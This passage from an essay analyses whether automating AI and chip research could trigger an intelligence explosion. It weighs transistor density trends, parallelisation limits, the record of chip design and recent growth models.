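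Defenders of acceleration usually assume that the physical work speeds up too. Yudkowsky gave his imagined engineers fast robots and sensors, and Hutter expects machines to build better machines at an accelerating pace. Thorstad replies that mining, building factories and generating energy will not all become thousands of times more efficient overnight. This is a good answer to predictions of an explosion within days, but it is weaker against predictions of one over ten or twenty years, because companies could rebuild much of the supply chain in that time.

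Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, questions another part of the equation, the assumption that λ is constant. If it is, enough researchers can produce any rate of progress. Trammell gives the example of a hypothetical robot factory whose managers bring in more and more of today's engineers. However many they bring in, the factory's productivity won't double in ten minutes, because the engineers have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

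In his model, a separate technology limits how many researchers can usefully work at once. It includes simulators that let engineers test many ideas in parallel and methods for coordinating teams of AI agents. If this technology improves as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the usual result holds. If it improves more slowly than the supply of researchers grows but faster than the field as a whole, growth still explodes, but later. If it improves more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

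Trammell writes about AI research, but the same reasoning applies to chips. A ratio below 1 would still rule out an explosion if other inputs stayed fixed, but a ratio of 5 no longer guarantees one. That ratio comes from a period when research effort grew about 7% a year, so it is poor evidence about what would happen if effort grew a thousandfold in a few years. Trammell still expects automated research to accelerate innovation greatly in many fields. He concludes only that nobody can predict when an explosion would happen from historical growth rates alone, and he proposes giving the same problem to larger and larger groups of agents to see when adding more stops helping.

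### Density is a poor measure of research power

The calculation for full replacement assumed that doubling transistor density doubles the number of AI researchers. But a laboratory can run only as many as it can pay for, so higher density helps by making computing cheaper. It now does this less than it used to, since a 2 nm transistor costs about as much as a 3 nm one. Without some other improvement, a laboratory with a fixed budget could run hardly any more AI researchers on the 2 nm node.

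Chips also improve in ways other than density, since newer transistors use less energy and designers can arrange them to suit the programs they run. Davidson's estimate is more useful here than Bloom's because it measures computing per dollar. Companies can also buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing grows about 3.3-fold a year, far faster than density. Research effort could therefore grow faster than density for as long as investors keep paying for chips, which makes the acceleration argument stronger in the short run but more dependent on investment.

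The ratio of 5 may also be out of date, because it rests on growth of 35% a year up to 2014. TSMC's announced nodes are on pace to double roughly every ten years, which is growth of about 7% a year. If research effort still grows 6.8% a year, the ratio of the two growth rates is about 1.

Even that figure is probably too high for a period of slowing growth. The derivation assumed that extra effort exactly offsets the rising difficulty. When growth slows, effort no longer fully offsets it, so the division overstates λ ÷ β. For density alone, the current ratio could well be below 1, in which case density would not accelerate even if research effort rose in proportion to it. A few years of one company's plans are weak evidence for this, especially since density may have risen in waves before, but they are at least as relevant to the next decade as an average that begins in 1971.

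Thorstad expects self-improving AI to meet physical limits of its own, and cites the end of Moore's law as a precedent. He describes the best transistors as only ten times as wide as an atom, but that can apply only to their thinnest parts, since whole transistors are much larger. Hutter's limit is the most efficient computer that the laws of physics allow, which is still very far off. The two views are compatible, because engineers may be close to the end of one way of improving chips but still far from the physical limits of computing. They may face a slow and expensive search for a new method before they can get closer to those limits.

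### What the design record adds

Computers have helped chip design more than any other part of chipmaking. In the industry roadmap's series, output per designer rose 300-fold, with much of the gain coming from design reuse. Designers' computers also improved enormously over the same years, but transistor counts still doubled only about every two years.

Faster computers alone did not speed up the doublings while people were still needed. Average design teams kept growing even after 2007, and designing larger chips used up much of the gain in computing power. Designers can only use the transistor density that process engineers make available, so even a perfect design program would not have brought the next node much sooner.

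The record is good evidence against the claim that better computers must bring faster progress because engineers use them. It is much weaker evidence about full automation, which no chip company has tried. Over those decades, computers supplemented the designers' work. An economy in which AI does all the work would have a much higher α than any in the historical data.

Design offers a faster loop than process development because a better design needs no new factory. A company can tape out a chip, wait a few months for the wafers and run its design agents on the new chips. But the gains from that loop may run out sooner. Cunningham and colleagues warn of a similar limit in AI research, where a program that already runs at 50% of the best possible efficiency can improve only twofold. In chip layout, Kahng and the roadmap group thought that better design could recover about one node's worth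 of wasted density. Specialising a chip for a given task can gain more, but eventually further specialisation stops helping.

### Recent models of the chip loop

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, describes three feedback loops, in which AI improves its own software, improves chip technology, or expands chip production. Forethought thinks each loop could drive acceleration, but expects the two hardware loops to start more gradually.

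*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) leaves hardware aside because a laboratory can use better software almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. The paper argues that preliminary evidence makes an explosion through software alone possible, and that governments should urgently prepare for one. On this view, the slowdown in Moore's law matters less because AI could improve a great deal while running on existing chips.

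Cunningham and colleagues calculate the return to AI software research in the same way as the ratio for chips, by dividing growth in output by growth in effort. They estimate that output and effort each about triple every year, so the return is 1. That is lower than the 5 in the historical chip record, though AI software research produces results much faster.

With a return of 1, the paper's model needs each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities to raise research productivity by at least 15% before progress can accelerate by itself. Engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported that its models made them four times as productive after the index rose about 16 points. That is about 9% per point, or around 60% of the required gain. The paper considers the fourfold figure very likely too high, but it finds that the effect has been growing and does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration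 in the near future. It leaves a model with a separate hardware sector to later work, so the 9% does not measure feedback through better chips.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two links between sectors: progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research everywhere. In the model, either effect can offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years.

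This matters for chips because the loop could start in software. Better software would let companies run more AI researchers on existing hardware, and some of them could work on transistors. Research effort could then rise faster than transistor density, however much each new node costs. Demand from AI companies has already helped TSMC spend more on research, though its announced density gains remain small.

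The six-year result is much more sensitive to the physical steps than to the historical ratio. Davidson and colleagues find that it holds despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough. For transistors, those tasks include running experiments on wafers, installing machines and building factories. In Lam Research's etching study, the cost of experiments fell by half, but only for a single simulated step, which is far less than automating a node.
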